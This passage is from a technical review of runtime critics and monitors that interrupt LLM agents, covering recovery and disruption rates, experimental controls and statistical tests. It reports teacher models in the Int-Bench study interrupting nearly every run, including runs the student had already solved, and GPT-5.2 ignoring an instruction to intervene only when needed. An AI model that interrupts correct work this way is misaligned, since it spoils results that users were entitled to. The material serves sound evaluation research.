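Vasudev and colleagues checked several possible explanations for the losses, mostly with Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA. To test whether the alarm threshold was badly chosen, they tried six values from 0.4 to 0.9. The agent solved between 43% and 54% of the questions, always fewer than the 57% it solved alone. Success did not vary regularly with the threshold and was only 48% at 0.9, where the critic should intervene least, so much of the variation is probably noise.

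A larger critic was no more accurate. The best of several versions with 14 billion parameters scored 0.927, while the small critic scored 0.936. The researchers used only the small critic in the intervention tests, so the tests don't show how a larger one would have affected the agents.

They also replaced the critic's judgement with simple rules.

| When the system rolled back a step | Tasks solved |
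|---|---|
| Never | 57.0% |
| At a random 20% of steps | 48.3% |
| At a random 50% of steps | 41.7% |
| At random, as often as the critic | 49.0% |
| Only after step 5 | 53.0% |
| When the critic's score passed 0.6 | 51.0% |
| When the critic's score passed 0.7 | 54.0% |

The critic beat the rate-matched control, random interventions at the same frequency, by only two points. That is less than the difference between the critic's own two scores at the same threshold, 51.0% here and 54.7% in the main test. Its timing may have been slightly better than random, but this test is too small to show it. Vasudev and colleagues conclude that most of the harm came from interrupting the agent at all, and the steep loss when the system interrupted half of all steps supports this. They ran this comparison for only one agent on one benchmark.

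A critic can have an AUROC of 0.94 and still time its interventions almost at random, because it can earn a high score without identifying which runs to interrupt. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two bug-fixing tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A score that rates every run of the second task as risky reaches an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs, but it cannot identify the one failure on the easy task or the one success on the hard one.

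In larger collections of repeated runs, a score based only on how often the same model failed the same task reached 0.945. When the researchers compared runs of one task by one model, monitors that read the first few steps scored between 0.50 and 0.55, barely better than guessing. The signal was stronger later in the run and for weaker agents. Shi and Assunção (2026) found much the same for seven recent bug-fixing models in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*. Neither study examined the critic of Vasudev and colleagues, so the results offer a plausible but undemonstrated explanation for that critic's poor timing.

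A critic that mainly recognises hard tasks will also tend to have a low recovery rate. Shi and Assunção illustrate this with an imaginary agent that solves easy tasks 90% of the time and hard ones 10% of the time. If the two kinds are equally common, nine in ten failures occur on hard tasks, where another attempt will probably fail too. A second attempt would usually fix a failure on an easy task, but the critic does not flag those failures.

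Better control over false alarms does not solve this problem either. *Learn then Bet* offers statistical guarantees on how often a monitor intervenes in runs that would have gone well, but not on how the intervention affects the run.

### What the message contains

Vasudev and colleagues also tested whether the wording of the warning had distracted the agents. Without any text, Qwen-3-8B scored 2.3 points higher than with the warning, and GLM-4.7 scored 2.3 points lower. When the system rolled back a step, leaving out the message lowered Qwen-3-8B's score by one point and GLM-4.7's by two. They infer that the effect depends on the agent, but these differences could all be chance, since the HotPotQA test could reliably detect only changes of about five points.

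They then replaced the stock warning with a short explanation that referred to the task and the flagged action. Qwen-3-8B improved from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its unmonitored score. MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. The agent's own model wrote the explanation, so the agent received no outside information. The message also included an instruction to stop and try a different approach, which is bad advice for an agent that is already right. In effect, the experiment applies the self-correction tests of Huang and colleagues in the middle of a run.

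These results do not rule out that good advice can help. *RIPPLE* (2026) describes an experiment that repeatedly restarted a coding agent from the same point in a run and changed only the critique it received. Compared with no critique, one that identified the cause of the problem and a way to fix it raised recovery by 23.1 points. A generic critique of the same length and style raised it by 2.2 points, and a misleading one lowered it by 14.2. Vasudev and colleagues used warnings that resemble the generic critique. They deliberately chose simple interventions and acknowledge that more targeted ones might spoil fewer tasks.

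Whether an intervention rescues a task also depends on the kind of failure. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) gave agents feedback on their errors and up to three more attempts. An agent running on Qwen3.5-9B, tested on a version of HotPotQA that required it to search for evidence, recovered from 24.2% of failures that had produced a visible error but only 1.5% of those that had not. A confident wrong answer gives the agent no visible error to correct, and a warning that the run may fail adds little.

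### Interrupting a right answer

Vasudev and colleagues report that every task the monitor spoiled was one the agent alone had solved in its first or second step (steps 0 and 1 in the paper). One HotPotQA question asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners that also means "ghost man". The agent alone answered "Gweilo" at once, but with the monitor it went through three interventions and finally answered in Chinese characters, which was marked wrong.

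Another question was which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent had the correct answer, Laurie Metcalf, but the critic intervened immediately and the agent began a search. The search triggered another intervention. After 18 steps the agent had used up its allowance without submitting the name.

Early interventions also rescued some tasks. When a question required the agent to identify a programme that Gay Byrne hosted from 1962 to 1999, the unmonitored agent guessed *Saturday Night Live*. The monitored agent did some research after three interventions and found *The Late Late Show*. The critic's warning was the same in every case, so it helped when the first answer was a bad guess and did harm when the first answer was right.

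In some spoiled tasks, the agent still knows the answer but fails to submit it properly. In one task, the agent was asked whether two novelists had each published more than 15 bestsellers. After an intervention, it reasoned correctly but submitted a line of code instead of "yes". Jin and colleagues found the same kind of failure on a much larger scale when they took a set of written instructions that an automated method had optimised for Qwen3.5-9B and gave it to a stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol. GPT-5.6-sol's score on HotPotQA questions with the evidence supplied fell from 62.0% to 13.6%. About three-quarters of its responses still contained a correct answer, but the instructions had led it to fill the answer field with a worksheet.

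To avoid early harm, Vasudev and colleagues recommend that the monitor not intervene in the first two steps, and they report that this recovers two to three points. *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on robots, cites this result as the reason for its safeguard against early harm.

Timing may not be the whole problem. All the spoiled tasks were quick successes, but that is weak evidence for blaming timing if most of the agents' successes were quick. If early interventions caused all the harm, a monitor that waited until after step 5 should have matched the unmonitored agent on HotPotQA. It scored four points lower, though chance could account for that. On ALFWorld, waiting removed the benefit. Qwen-3-8B completed 4.3% of the tasks with late rollbacks and 5.8% with late warnings, no better than without a monitor. In the *RIPPLE* experiment, delaying the critique lowered recovery by 16.9 points.

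A monitor might instead wait only when the agent is likely to correct itself. *When to Intervene?* (2026) describes a system that predicts which errors an agent will leave unresolved. For one of the three models tested, about 71% of the errors the system flagged remained unresolved, and it caught about 59% of all unresolved errors. Even with that system, the agent would have fixed roughly three in ten flagged errors by itself.

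Xiao and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that interrupting a run that is going well can make it fail. They copied ALFWorld runs at a chosen moment, let one copy continue undisturbed and made the agent in the other look around again. The model always chose its most likely next words, so random sampling did not cause the differences between copies. Of the 93 runs that succeeded when left undisturbed, six failed after the extra look. In a separate set of 67 tasks, they asked the agent to rethink its plan without giving it any new information, much as the appended warnings do. The success rate fell by 14.9 percentage points when nothing was wrong and rose by only 1.5 when the agent had been working from outdated information.

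### What a perfect critic could achieve

If a critic intervened in every run that would otherwise fail and in no others, it would spoil nothing, and the gain would be p·r. Vasudev and colleagues estimated this ceiling for calibrated rollback on HotPotQA. They compared it with a second ceiling, in which the agent attempts each question twice without a monitor and a perfect judge picks the better attempt.

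| Agent | No monitor | Perfect failure prediction | Perfect choice between two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

Even a perfect critic would have added no more than eight points, because rollback rescued few of the failed runs. A plain second attempt rescued more. For MiniMax-M2.1, a second attempt rescued 11 of every 36 failures, while rollback rescued four. The paper concludes that developers with computation to spare should often run the agent several times and choose the best result.

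That advice depends on having someone or something to make the choice. A perfect judge already has the right answers, and Shi and Assunção show that this alone produces large gains. In their example, a model that solves 70% of tasks reaches 91% with two attempts if success depends only on luck and the judge always recognises a successful attempt. Developers may come close to this when code has to pass tests, but they usually cannot for open questions.

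Vasudev and colleagues tried real judges, with poor results. A language model that saw only the final answers picked the right one 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Choosing the run with the lower predicted risk of failure raised GLM-4.7's score by 1.5 points and lowered Qwen-3-8B's by 2.6, but only 11 and 8 questions, respectively, had one right and one wrong attempt. The ceilings show that two attempts contain more right answers than one interrupted attempt, but not that a developer can find them.

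### How far the measured rates can be trusted

The formula needs no test, because it follows from the definitions and holds for any set of before-and-after results, whatever the monitor does. When the paper uses the formula to explain the fall on HotPotQA and the rise on ALFWorld, it is restating those results in terms of p, r and d. The same applies to a further experiment in which the agents wrote each software patch in a single attempt. The paper argues that r should then be close to zero, so intervention would not help at any failure rate. Qwen-3-8B did solve no more tasks with the monitor, but the test had 30 tasks and could not have detected a change smaller than 12 points. MiniMax-M2.1 solved no tasks under any condition.

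The argument therefore depends on the measured rates, and some of these are inconsistent with the reported success rates. Across HotPotQA and GAIA combined, the paper counts 58 rescued and 13 spoiled tasks for GLM-4.7, 66 and 31 for Qwen-3-8B, and 61 and 62 for MiniMax-M2.1. With those counts, the monitor should have raised the success rates of the first two agents and left the third's about the same. But no version of the monitor raised any agent's success rate on either benchmark, and MiniMax-M2.1's fell by between 26 and 35 points.

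The ceilings offer another way to recover the rates. Perfect prediction adds p·r, so the gap between that ceiling and the real result with the monitor must be (1 − p)·d. For calibrated rollback on HotPotQA, this gives:

| Agent | Failure rate alone (p) | Recovery rate (r) | Disruption rate (d) | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 43% | 0.18 | 0.18 | 49% |
| GLM-4.7 | 30% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 36% |
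| MiniMax-M2.1 | 36% | 0.11 | 0.47 | 81% |

These rates are consistent with the success figures and close to the ratio the paper reports separately for MiniMax-M2.1, 7.3 tasks spoiled for each one rescued. The result for GLM-4.7 is the opposite of the ALFWorld pilot. Its recovery rate was clearly higher than its disruption rate, but it lost slightly more tasks than it gained because it had so many successes to lose. GLM-4.7 and Qwen-3-8B had so few rescued and spoiled tasks that ordinary variation between runs could account for most of them. Only MiniMax-M2.1's disruption rate clearly needs another explanation.

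The paper attributes part of the difference between agents to how often the critic interrupted them. Calibration cut interventions from 2.50 to 0.73 per task for GLM-4.7, but only from 2.78 to 2.71 for MiniMax-M2.1. Frequency cannot be the main reason, though, because rollback with uncalibrated scores interrupted GLM-4.7 almost as often as MiniMax-M2.1, and GLM-4.7's HotPotQA score stayed at 70.3%. Interruptions hurt MiniMax-M2.1's performance more, and a developer could not have predicted that from the critic's accuracy.

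### Testing a monitor before deployment

For this reason, Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot in which a developer runs 50 to 100 tasks with and without the monitor, calculates p, r and d, and switches the monitor on only if p exceeds d/(r + d) by a safe margin. Within the pilot, p exceeds d/(r + d) exactly when the monitor raises the success rate, but the separate rates also show whether a poor result comes from too few rescues or too many spoiled tasks.

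A pilot of this size can detect large losses but is poor at detecting small gains. If a monitor spoils 30% of all tasks and rescues 4%, as happened to MiniMax-M2.1, 50 tasks give an estimated loss of 26 points with a margin of error of about 15. The ALFWorld pilot's predicted gain of 4.5 points would have a margin of about 11 points with 50 tasks, and at best 6.5 if the agent attempted each task three times. An agent that fails 89% of its tasks also solves only five or six out of 50, so the estimate of d depends on very few cases. In the full test, the kind of rollback that the researchers recommend for pilots gained 1.1 points with Qwen-3-8B and 0.3 with GLM-4.7. The pilot overstated the gain, though it predicted the right direction as far as one can tell from such small changes.

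The results give little reason to expect that developers can measure r and d once and use them in the formula wherever the failure rate is known. Xiao and colleagues kept the agent, the tasks and the intervention the same and changed only what the agent had last been shown. Over 106 tasks, an immediate extra look rescued two and spoiled six when the agent's information was current, and rescued 17 and spoiled ten when it was out of date. Vasudev and colleagues also warn against transferring rates from one kind of task to another, and they checked their pilot only against further ALFWorld tasks.

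A pilot therefore has to use the same agent, intervention and kind of task as the planned deployment, and the developer has to repeat it when any of these changes. It can be small if the options differ enough. On each benchmark, Jin and colleagues used 20 tasks with known answers to choose which of several models to run, which gave better results at lower cost than always using the stronger model. Choosing separately for each task did not beat a simple fixed set-up.

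## How to tell whether the monitor made the difference

Agents usually choose their words partly at random, so they can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. Some of the tasks that a pilot counts as rescued or spoiled would therefore have had a different outcome even without the monitor. Vasudev and colleagues ran their agents three times on the same 100 HotPotQA questions without a monitor, and the best and worst runs differed by three points for Qwen-3-8B and by eight points for each of the other two agents.

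### Changes that happen by chance

Suppose an agent always solves 40 of 100 tasks, never solves 30, and solves each of the other 30 half the time. Two runs without a monitor will each solve about 55 tasks, but not the same 55. On average, the results are:

| | Solved in the second run | Failed in the second run |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in the first run | 47.5 | 7.5 |
| Failed in the first run | 7.5 | 37.5 |

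A monitor that did nothing during the second run would appear to have a recovery rate of 17% (7.5 of 45 failures) and a disruption rate of 14% (7.5 of 55 successes). At this agent's failure rate of 45%, the apparent recoveries and disruptions cancel out, so the pilot correctly shows no gain. They do not cancel out at other failure rates. On harder tasks, where the agent fails 80% of the time, the same two rates would predict a gain of more than ten points from a monitor that does nothing. This is another reason not to apply r and d measured on one kind of task to another kind.

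Rerunning only the failed tasks raises the number solved even without a monitor. About 7.5 of the 45 failed tasks succeed on the second attempt, while the 55 solved tasks aren't rerun and so can't fail, which brings the total from 55 to about 62.5. If researchers test a monitor only on failed runs, its measured gain includes this increase.

The ceilings that Vasudev and colleagues report for perfect intervention probably include the same effect, because they are calculated by keeping every original success and giving the agent another attempt at every failure. For all three agents, always picking the better of two unmonitored attempts gained more than perfectly aimed rollback, so chance could account for all of the rollback's benefit.

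### Testing paired results

The exact McNemar test checks whether rescues outnumber spoiled tasks by more than chance would explain. It ignores tasks with the same result in both runs, because they don't show whether the monitor helped or hurt. If the monitor makes no difference, each remaining task is equally likely to be rescued or spoiled.

Suppose 20 of 100 tasks have different outcomes with and without the monitor. If the monitor rescued 15 and spoiled 5, luck is an unlikely explanation, because the probability of a split at least that uneven in 20 fair coin tosses is about 0.04. If it rescued 12 and spoiled 8, the success rate still rose by four points, but a monitor that did nothing would show a difference at least that large about half the time. The same test applies to losses. In the Qwen-3-8B example, with 7 questions rescued and 11 spoiled, the probability is 0.48, so that round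 alone does not show that the monitor did any harm.

The test also helps estimate how many tasks an experiment needs. If a fifth of tasks have different outcomes with and without the monitor, an experiment with around 160 tasks has an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of ten percentage points at the usual 5% significance threshold. Detecting a gain of five points takes more than 600 tasks.

A statistical test can show that an improvement is unlikely to be luck, but the monitor may also give the agent extra text, time and attempts. Each of these could explain the improvement, so each needs a separate control.

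### The ladder of controls

| Control | What happens during the run | Explanation it rules out if the monitor does better |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | The agent works alone | The agent would have done as well by itself |
| Pass-through | The monitor runs, but the system forwards everything unchanged | The surrounding machinery caused the gain |
| Silent action | The system undoes a step or pauses, but adds no text | Undoing or pausing was enough |
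| Rate-matched random timing | The system intervenes as often as the monitor, at random moments | Any moment would have done |
| Placebo message | The agent receives a message of the same form, length and timing without useful content | Any message would have done |
| Equal computation | The agent works alone and spends the monitor's tokens on further attempts | More attempts would have done as well |

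A pass-through run, in which the monitor runs but doesn't change any messages, can still differ from a run with no monitor. The monitor's calls take time, so a login may expire, a web page may change or the agent may reach a time limit. The software that relays messages may alter line breaks and labels or shorten long outputs. If the agent and the monitor share a limit on calls or tokens, the agent has fewer left. The agent's instructions may also include a sentence about the monitor, and an agent that expects someone to check its work may behave differently. The pass-through run has to keep that sentence, and a second version without it would show how the sentence affects the agent. A later section covers the same question for passive logging of pricing agents.

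Small differences in format can confound an experiment. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) compared several ways of showing a small agent its failed tool calls. The instructions originally contained a sample dialogue with speaker labels, and the models copied the label "you:" into their replies, which the software then rejected. Because they did this more often in some conditions than in others, the effect of the sample's layout was mixed with the effect under study, and Gumaan had to discard the run and start again.

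Silent controls, which remove an intervention's text, suit rollbacks and pauses because these still do something without it. A warning without its text should have the same effect as a pass-through. But when Vasudev and colleagues removed the text of their warnings, Qwen-3-8B still scored 5.0 points below its unmonitored result on HotPotQA, and GLM-4.7 scored 1.6 points below. Chance could explain both differences. If it doesn't, part of the loss that the paper attributes to warnings came from connecting the agent to the monitor.

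A rate-matched control, which intervenes as often as the monitor, tests the monitor's timing. In the experiment described earlier, the critic beat such a control by only two points. Matching the rate alone may not be enough, because an interruption at the first step can do more harm than one at the tenth. A simple solution is to have the control intervene in one task at the steps where the monitor intervened in another. The monitor should still write the advice to fit the new step, because otherwise the comparison changes the content as well as the timing.

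*Prompting Against Persona Drift (2026)* shows how the effect of when a system intervenes can be confused with the effect of how often it does. A model plays a person with ADHD in a 28-turn conversation, and judges rate the conversation after every four turns. The system intervenes three times under a fixed schedule, or up to five times under an adaptive schedule that depends on the ratings. The judges run in every conversation, which is good practice because it keeps the setup the same under both schedules. But if the schedules lead to different numbers of interventions, either the number or the timing could explain a difference in results.

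Placebo messages are hard to design because any message has content that may affect the agent. A generic message may still encourage the agent to reconsider, and real advice written for another task keeps the right style but may mislead. The misleading critique in the *RIPPLE* experiment lowered recovery, so even an empty message would have looked helpful in comparison. An experiment that uses a placebo therefore also needs a condition with no message.

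In an equal-computation control, the unmonitored agent gets extra tokens for new attempts. The number has to equal the monitor's tokens plus those used in any extra steps that its interventions cause. Choosing among the attempts with a perfect judge would make the control unrealistically strong. The monitor's own model is a fairer judge because a developer who runs the monitor already has it.

### Continuing from the same prefix

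Another weakness of comparing whole runs is that the monitored and unmonitored runs have often diverged by chance before the monitor first intervenes, so the agent may be in a different situation in each. The best control starts every continuation from the same prefix. The monitor runs in pass-through mode, and the system saves the state of the run when the monitor would first have intervened. From that state, the agent continues several times with the real message, several times with a placebo and several times with no message.

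All the continuations then share one history, and those with no message show how often the agent would have recovered by itself. The design also leaves out tasks in which the monitor would never have intervened, since those tasks can only add noise. But it measures the effect of a single intervention, not the monitor's combined effect over a run. The researcher must also be able to copy the environment, including its files and databases, which is impossible when the agent works on a live website or sends real emails.

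The agent has to sample its words at random in these continuations. If it always picks the most likely next word, it will in principle take the same action every time it continues from the same prefix. Gumaan measured this effect by deleting failed tool calls from the transcript of an agent that always picked the most likely word. Without any record of the failure, the agent was back in the situation that had produced it, and 80% of its failed calls repeated an earlier failure. If the no-message control were run without random sampling, the agent would seem unable to recover alone, and almost any message would seem to help.

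*SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) comes close to the ideal design, although the messages come from other agents instead of a monitor. In artificial office tasks, such as making a payment that may need approval, a team of agents sends a recommendation to a final agent, the executor. The executor can check that the policy allows the operation and then carry it out, carry it out directly, or do nothing. Zhu held the team's work fixed and gave the executor the real message, a neutral message in the same format, or no message. The results for teams of four cover 960 matched cases (48 tasks, each run five times with each of four models).

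| Message to the executor | Completed the task when the policy allowed it | Violated the policy when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 96.5% | 21.4% |
| Placebo | 65.9% | 5.0% |
| None | 55.9% | 1.0% |

The placebo raised task completion by ten points although it contained no useful information. If the test had compared the real message only with no message, the whole gain of about 41 points would have seemed to come from the message's content. The executor was safest with no message partly because it did less, so a safety test also has to measure completed tasks.

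In a follow-up with 959 of the frozen messages, Zhu found that the executor violated the policy in 218 cases when it received the real message. Withholding the message removed 209 of those violations but created 31 in cases where the executor had followed the policy, so the total fell to 40, a reduction of 82%. A researcher who reran only the 218 cases with violations would have missed the 31 new ones and calculated a reduction of 96%.

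Zhu also ran some prompts three times unchanged, and the executor's choice varied in 14 of 192 cases (7%). When Zhu changed only the name of the message's sender, the executor chose a different action in 60 of 959 cases (6%). That proportion is close to the one for identical prompts, and the overall rate of violations hardly changed, so the result is weak evidence that the name had an effect.

### Showing a model why its code failed

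When a model's program fails its tests, developers often show the model the failed code and ask for a correction. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, tested what each part of such a message contributes, using Python exercises and three coding models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The main sample was 290 model-exercise pairs in which the model had failed the basic tests on all eight earlier attempts. The model then had four new attempts under each condition, and İşcan counted the exercise as solved if at least one of them passed both the basic tests and a further set that no prompt revealed.

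| What the model saw besides the exercise | Solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 |
| An instruction to write a corrected, different solution | 23 |
| Facts about the failed tests | 15 |
| The failed code and the instruction | 8 |
| The failed code, the instruction and generic advice (placebo) | 11 |
| The failed code, the instruction and facts about the failed tests | 26 |

The facts were the inputs and expected outputs of up to six tests that the program had failed. The placebo replaced them with the same number of generic bullet points, and the two prompts had almost the same average length, 1,483 and 1,476 characters. The model solved 22 exercises only with the facts and 7 only with the placebo. The p-value is 0.004 on İşcan's one-sided test and 0.008 on the two-sided test described above. The content of the feedback therefore mattered, at least in this sample.

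But feedback was no better than new attempts without any feedback. Each solved 26 exercises, including 20 that the other did not. The failed code had lowered the number of solved exercises, and the facts made up for that loss. A placebo control alone would have made this feedback look valuable, but the equal-computation control shows that a developer could have left it out. Computation was not matched exactly, because every condition had the same number of attempts but the prompts with code and facts were more than three times as long as the bare exercise. The extra computation makes the feedback look slightly better than it was.

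The 26 exercises that the models solved without feedback also show the effect of chance. After eight failures, four more attempts still solved 9% of the exercises. A study that showed every model its failed tests, with no comparison condition, would have counted all 26 as repairs.

To find out what caused the harm, İşcan added the condition with only the instruction. The difference between that condition and no message was three exercises, which could easily be due to chance. Adding the failed code reduced the number solved by another 15. But the code also lengthened the prompt from 478 to 1,290 characters on average, so the drop could be due to the wrong code, the longer prompt, or both.

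The evidence that the feedback's content matters is weaker than the main result suggests. In a second sample of 60 pairs, the direction reversed, with the agent solving three exercises only with the placebo and one only with the facts. Those numbers are too small to overturn the main result, but they do not support it either. İşcan also noticed that when the earlier program had passed at least a third of its tests, the agent solved ten more exercises with code and facts as feedback than with new attempts. In later experiments on such cases, the two strongest kinds of feedback only tied with a placebo.

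### Shuffled feedback

*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write tests for programming problems. A good test accepts correct programs and exposes faulty ones. The model worked in three rounds, and after each round it received feedback on which faulty programs each of its earlier tests had exposed. The placebo kept the same prompt, history and numbers of exposed programs, but shuffled which test had exposed which program. In another condition, the model made separate attempts without feedback and produced the same number of candidate tests.

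The researchers measured the share of faulty programs that the tests exposed, using only programs that were not used in the feedback. The table shows the differences in percentage points.

| Problems and model | Real feedback against separate attempts | Placebo against separate attempts | Real feedback against placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 114 problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | −6.1 | −6.2 | +0.1 |
| 114 problems, Qwen3.5-9B | +2.7 | +3.2 | −0.5 |
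| 138 problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | −9.4 | −11.4 | +2.0 |
| 138 problems, Qwen3.5-9B | +4.8 | +4.5 | +0.3 |

Comparison with the placebo shows that almost all of the difference comes from the three-round format. The newer model handled the longer, more complicated prompts, while the older one lost many tests because it formatted them incorrectly. Without the placebo, the results would suggest that execution feedback harms the older model and helps the newer one.

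Only one of the four differences between real and shuffled feedback is distinguishable from zero. On the 138 problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored two points higher with real feedback, with an interval from 0.1 to 3.9. Real feedback had also given that model slightly more usable tests to choose from. When Liang and colleagues kept equal numbers of usable tests from both conditions, the difference changed to −0.3. They made this adjustment after the fact, and it could not change what the model had seen in earlier rounds, so it shows that the gain is fragile but doesn't disprove it.

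The researchers do not claim that the details of the feedback are worthless. They had decided in advance that differences of less than two points would not matter in practice, and neither model's result on the 138 problems was precise enough to show whether the details mattered by that standard. The placebo also kept the numbers, so the model could still see how much progress it was making. The test is weaker because the researchers designed the placebo after seeing the results of real feedback on the 114 problems. It is also weaker because they relaxed the entry rule for the other group when too few problems qualified, although they did this before running any model on those problems.

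The study also shows how a faulty scoring method can produce a false gain. In another experiment, an automatic procedure varied the model's tests. When the researchers judged the results against a single accepted program, the procedure appeared to raise the score by 10.6 to 13.4 points. When they discarded tests on which other accepted programs disagreed, the change was between −1.5 and +2.2 points. Calling the model two more times to produce the same number of candidate tests scored 6.0 to 18.8 points higher than the procedure. The same kind of error could inflate a monitor's measured benefit if the monitor's own model also judges whether the agent recovered.

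### Agents that repeat a failed call

Agents often repeat a tool call that has just failed, and a monitor that watches for loops will tell them to stop. Gumaan measured how the record of a failure affects the next call in six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Each model chose among four possible calls. The average probability of choosing the one that had failed rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% after the model had seen the call and its error message.

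Gumaan then kept the call and varied the reply to it. With a neutral reply, which acknowledged the call without indicating whether it had worked, 83% of the effect remained. Lengthening the neutral reply to match the error message did not reduce the effect. When the transcript showed a different call failing, most of the effect disappeared. That control probably understates how much the exact wording matters, because the substitute call shared most of its text with the original and the model could still copy from it.

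These results suggest that the models mainly copied text already in their context. Neither more detailed error messages nor an instruction not to repeat failed calls measurably changed the probability of a repeat. Replacing the failed call with a short description removed 76% of the effect. In a check on two of the models, a bare note that an attempt had failed worked at least as well as the description, so the benefit came from removing the call, not from the description.

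Gumaan also let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 tasks.

| What happens after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeat an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| The call and the error message stay in the transcript | 42% | 31% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% |
| A description replaces the call | 33% | 16% |
| The system deletes the failed step | 33% | 80% |
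| The call stays, but the system prevents exact repeats | 42% | 8% |

The intervention nearly eliminated repeats, but the agent did not solve more tasks. If developers judge a monitor by whether the loop stops, as in the recovery figure for Wink, it could look very successful even when it doesn't help the agent solve more tasks.

The instruction appears to have helped, since four more tasks were solved with it than under the standard arrangement. Gumaan reports an interval of 4 to 33 points for this gain, which excludes zero. The exact paired test gives weaker evidence. Even if the instruction turned four failures into successes and caused no new failures, the probability of a result this one-sided by chance is 0.125. The gain may be real, but 24 tasks are too few to establish it.

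### From program feedback to monitors

All three studies found that the form of feedback can matter as much as its content. Liang and colleagues also found that the same format helped one model and harmed another. None of the studies shows that a monitor's advice is useless, because their largest model has nine billion parameters and larger models may use advice better. In SmolLM2, the only family that Gumaan tested at more than one size, the larger models copied less. A trend line through all six models suggests that the effect would disappear at around 38 billion parameters, but the estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion when one model at a time is left out, and Gumaan warns against relying on it.

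A monitor's message also differs from a test result in accuracy and detail. Test results are usually accurate, but a monitor may misdiagnose the problem, as Cadence did in many failed runs. A capable monitor can, however, identify where the problem is and how to fix it, as the most helpful critiques in the *RIPPLE* experiment did, whereas a test result shows only that something is wrong. How much the message's content contributes therefore depends on what information the monitor has that the agent lacks, so researchers need to measure it with a placebo control for each combination of monitor and agent.

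The studies also don't test timing, because their feedback arrives after every attempt or failed call. A monitor has to decide when to intervene, and random timing is the only control in the ladder that tests that decision.

### A minimal experiment

A developer can test a monitor that gives advice with 200 tasks and six conditions:

1. Run the agent with no monitor.
2. Run it with the monitor in pass-through mode.
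3. Run it with the real monitor, recording every intervention and all the tokens used.
4. Run it with the real monitor's timing, but replace each message with a fixed, neutral one of similar length and layout.
5. Run it with real advice at the wrong moments, using the steps at which the monitor intervened in another task.
6. Run it with no monitor and let it make new attempts until it has used as many tokens as in the monitored run. The monitor's model then chooses which attempt to submit.

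For a monitor that undoes steps, a silent rollback replaces the neutral message. The agent should use the same sampling settings as in deployment, and its tasks should resemble those it will face there. The developer has to settle the monitor's settings, the scoring method and the main comparison before the runs begin. Tests or people should score the results, not the monitor, and the people should not know which condition produced each result.

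The number of tasks whose outcomes change between the unmonitored and pass-through runs shows how much the agent's results vary from run to run. If most of the changes go in one direction, the monitoring machinery itself is affecting the agent. For every other comparison, the developer counts rescued and spoiled tasks and applies the exact paired test. Each added comparison makes a false positive more likely, so the developer needs to correct for this, for example with the Holm method that İşcan used. Repeating the whole experiment makes the results more precise, but five runs of the same 40 tasks provide less information than one run of 200 different tasks. Liang and colleagues averaged the repeated results for each task before comparing conditions.

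The pattern of results then points to a decision:

- If the monitor beats the pass-through run but not the neutral message, a fixed reminder would do the same work without a model to write advice.
- If it beats the neutral message but not the wrong moments, its advice is useful but its timing is not, and a simple schedule could replace the trigger.
- If it beats both but not the extra attempts, the advice works but the tokens would be better spent on retries, unless the agent's actions are irreversible and it has only one attempt.

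With 200 tasks, a monitor may fail to beat a control only because the difference is smaller than about ten points. A developer who cares about smaller gains needs more tasks or, if the environment can be saved and restored, continuations from the same prefix. These continuations can replace the neutral-message condition with little extra computation, because the agent does not have to repeat the part of the run before the intervention.

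## Deciding whether an intervention is worth making

Developers can use controlled experiments to measure whether a monitor's interventions helped on average, but the monitor has to judge beforehand whether each intervention will help, using only the transcript so far. The simplest approach is to show a language model that transcript and ask it whether to step in.

### What prompted models do when left to judge

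*AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this called Int-Bench. A "student", the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, works through a problem alone, writing out its reasoning. A "teacher", a larger model, then reads that reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece, the teacher can wait for more or send the student a message, but it can send only one. If it sends one, the student discards everything it wrote after that point, reads the message and works on to a new answer. The problems were 500 pieces of faulty code, 500 mathematics questions and 500 brain teasers. Four teachers went through all of them three times.

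The teachers intervened in 90% of the episodes, on average 18% of the way through the student's reasoning. On the faulty code, GPT-5.2 intervened every time, after an average of 52 characters, which is less than a line of text. Telling it to intervene only if truly necessary made no difference, and neither did using GPT-5.2 as the student too. When the researchers showed it 300 characters at a time, it intervened after the first 300. Gemini 3 Flash intervened less often, in 37% of the mathematics episodes and in only 13% of those that the student had solved alone.

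The set-up encouraged this eagerness, because every teacher could see the correct solution and its instructions did not discourage sending messages. A monitor rarely has the solution to the agent's task, so the results are better evidence of how readily models interrupt than of how good a monitor's advice would be. Developers can also train a monitor to stay silent, which a later section covers.

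A wrong answer became right in 25.5% of the interventions, and a right answer became wrong in 5.4%. These are shares of all interventions, whereas the recovery rate counts only those where the student's original answer was wrong, and the disruption rate only those where it was right. Judging by how often the teachers intervened on each kind of problem, the original answer was wrong in about 62% of the interventions, so the recovery rate is roughly 41% and the disruption rate roughly 14%.

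Int-Bench had no pass-through control, in which the student would continue from the same point without a message. In one condition the student had to answer at once, without further reasoning, but it still received the teacher's message. Both rates therefore include answers that would have changed by chance. Chance explains less of the 20-point net gain, because the teachers interrupted nearly every run, good or bad.

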